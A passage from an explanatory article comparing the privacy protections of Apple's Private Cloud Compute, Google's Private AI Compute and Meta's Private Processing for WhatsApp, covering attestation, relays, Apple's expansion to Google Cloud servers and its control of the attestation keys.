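None of these faults let the researchers read other people's requests, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token to use the service. The missing checks matter more as evidence that the running service can differ from its documentation. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified the documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

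The team saw no sign that a user's earlier requests affected later answers, which is consistent with Apple's promise. This is weak evidence that the nodes keep nothing, since a node could store a prompt without using it in an answer.

### Nodes in Google's data centres

Until 2026 the nodes used only Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would go to Google Cloud, on servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors that support TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple needed these servers for its most demanding features, such as complex reasoning and tool use.

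Apple used the technology behind Google's Gemini models to train its own models, which it runs under its own privacy rules, according to Expansión's *No es Gemini* (2026), a report on an Apple press briefing. About 60% of requests never leave the device. Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, began its beta release in English in September 2026 and added five more languages in October, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Clubic's *Les gens n'ont pas besoin de savoir* reports that it was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union that autumn.

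The move exposes the service to forged Intel reports like those in the TEE.fail attack. Apple requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data, and it keeps an append-only record of every Google server in the service. A forged Intel report from a computer outside the record should therefore fail. The protection would be weaker against a Google insider if the second piece of evidence came from the Titan chip, because Google makes that chip and controls the building.

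In addition to relying on the virtual machine's isolation, Apple publishes the firmware and the host's operating system, and devices check them. This matters because an implant in a server's management chip can survive reinstalling the operating system. Devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple said in June that the Google nodes would gradually reach full protection over the summer preview, so the earliest users may have had less protection than the design describes.

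### Google's and Meta's versions

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its Gemini models. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal published in June for an open service of this kind, treated Apple's design as the best available and criticized Google's because the software was closed and outsiders had no copy to inspect. By September, Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026).

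Google also plans to let the service keep information between tasks. Until now it has erased everything when a task ends, as Apple's nodes do. In the new design, Google's servers will store each user's information encrypted, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. The protected part of the server will decrypt the information briefly when the model needs it. This makes the assistant more useful, but an implant could steal more. On a node that keeps nothing, an implant can read only the requests that arrive while it is there, but one in Google's protected software might also read months of stored context when a user next opened it.

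Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp has many of the same parts. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* lists anonymous credentials, an independent relay, restricted logs and transparency reports that users can view in the app.

Outside testers have found faults in how all three services hide their users' identities. For Google, the security company NCC Group (2025) found that timing differences at the relay might reveal a chosen user under certain conditions, though it rated the attack hard to carry out. Trail of Bits, another security company, found an error in Meta's use of its relay that could have identified users. Apple's linkable tokens are a similar fault. Encrypting a request is well understood, but hiding who sent it depends on several systems and companies each doing their part.

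### One company on both sides

Apple makes the chips, certifies the nodes, approves the software, runs the log, and writes the program on the user's device that checks everything. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praised the protection against singling out users but objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A company with those keys could, in principle, certify a false node that reported an approved release while running something else. The log wouldn't reveal this, because the reported measurement would be on it.

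Apple replies that researchers can inspect its software and confirm that it matches the log. This is much more than most AI providers offer, and it makes it risky for Apple to publish a harmful release. Dittmar and colleagues found limits to this inspection. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and researchers can't compile that code into the same program that Apple ships. They have to study the finished program, which is harder to understand because Apple has removed its labels.

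Inspecting the software also doesn't answer the objection about keys, because a false node wouldn't run the inspected software. The outside observer of the hardware checks and the independent relay companies are better answers, because Apple couldn't attack a chosen person without deceiving the observer or getting the relays' cooperation. On Google Cloud, Apple would also need other manufacturers' hardware to produce false evidence, so those nodes would be harder for Apple to fake alone, though they depend on more companies than Apple's own nodes do.
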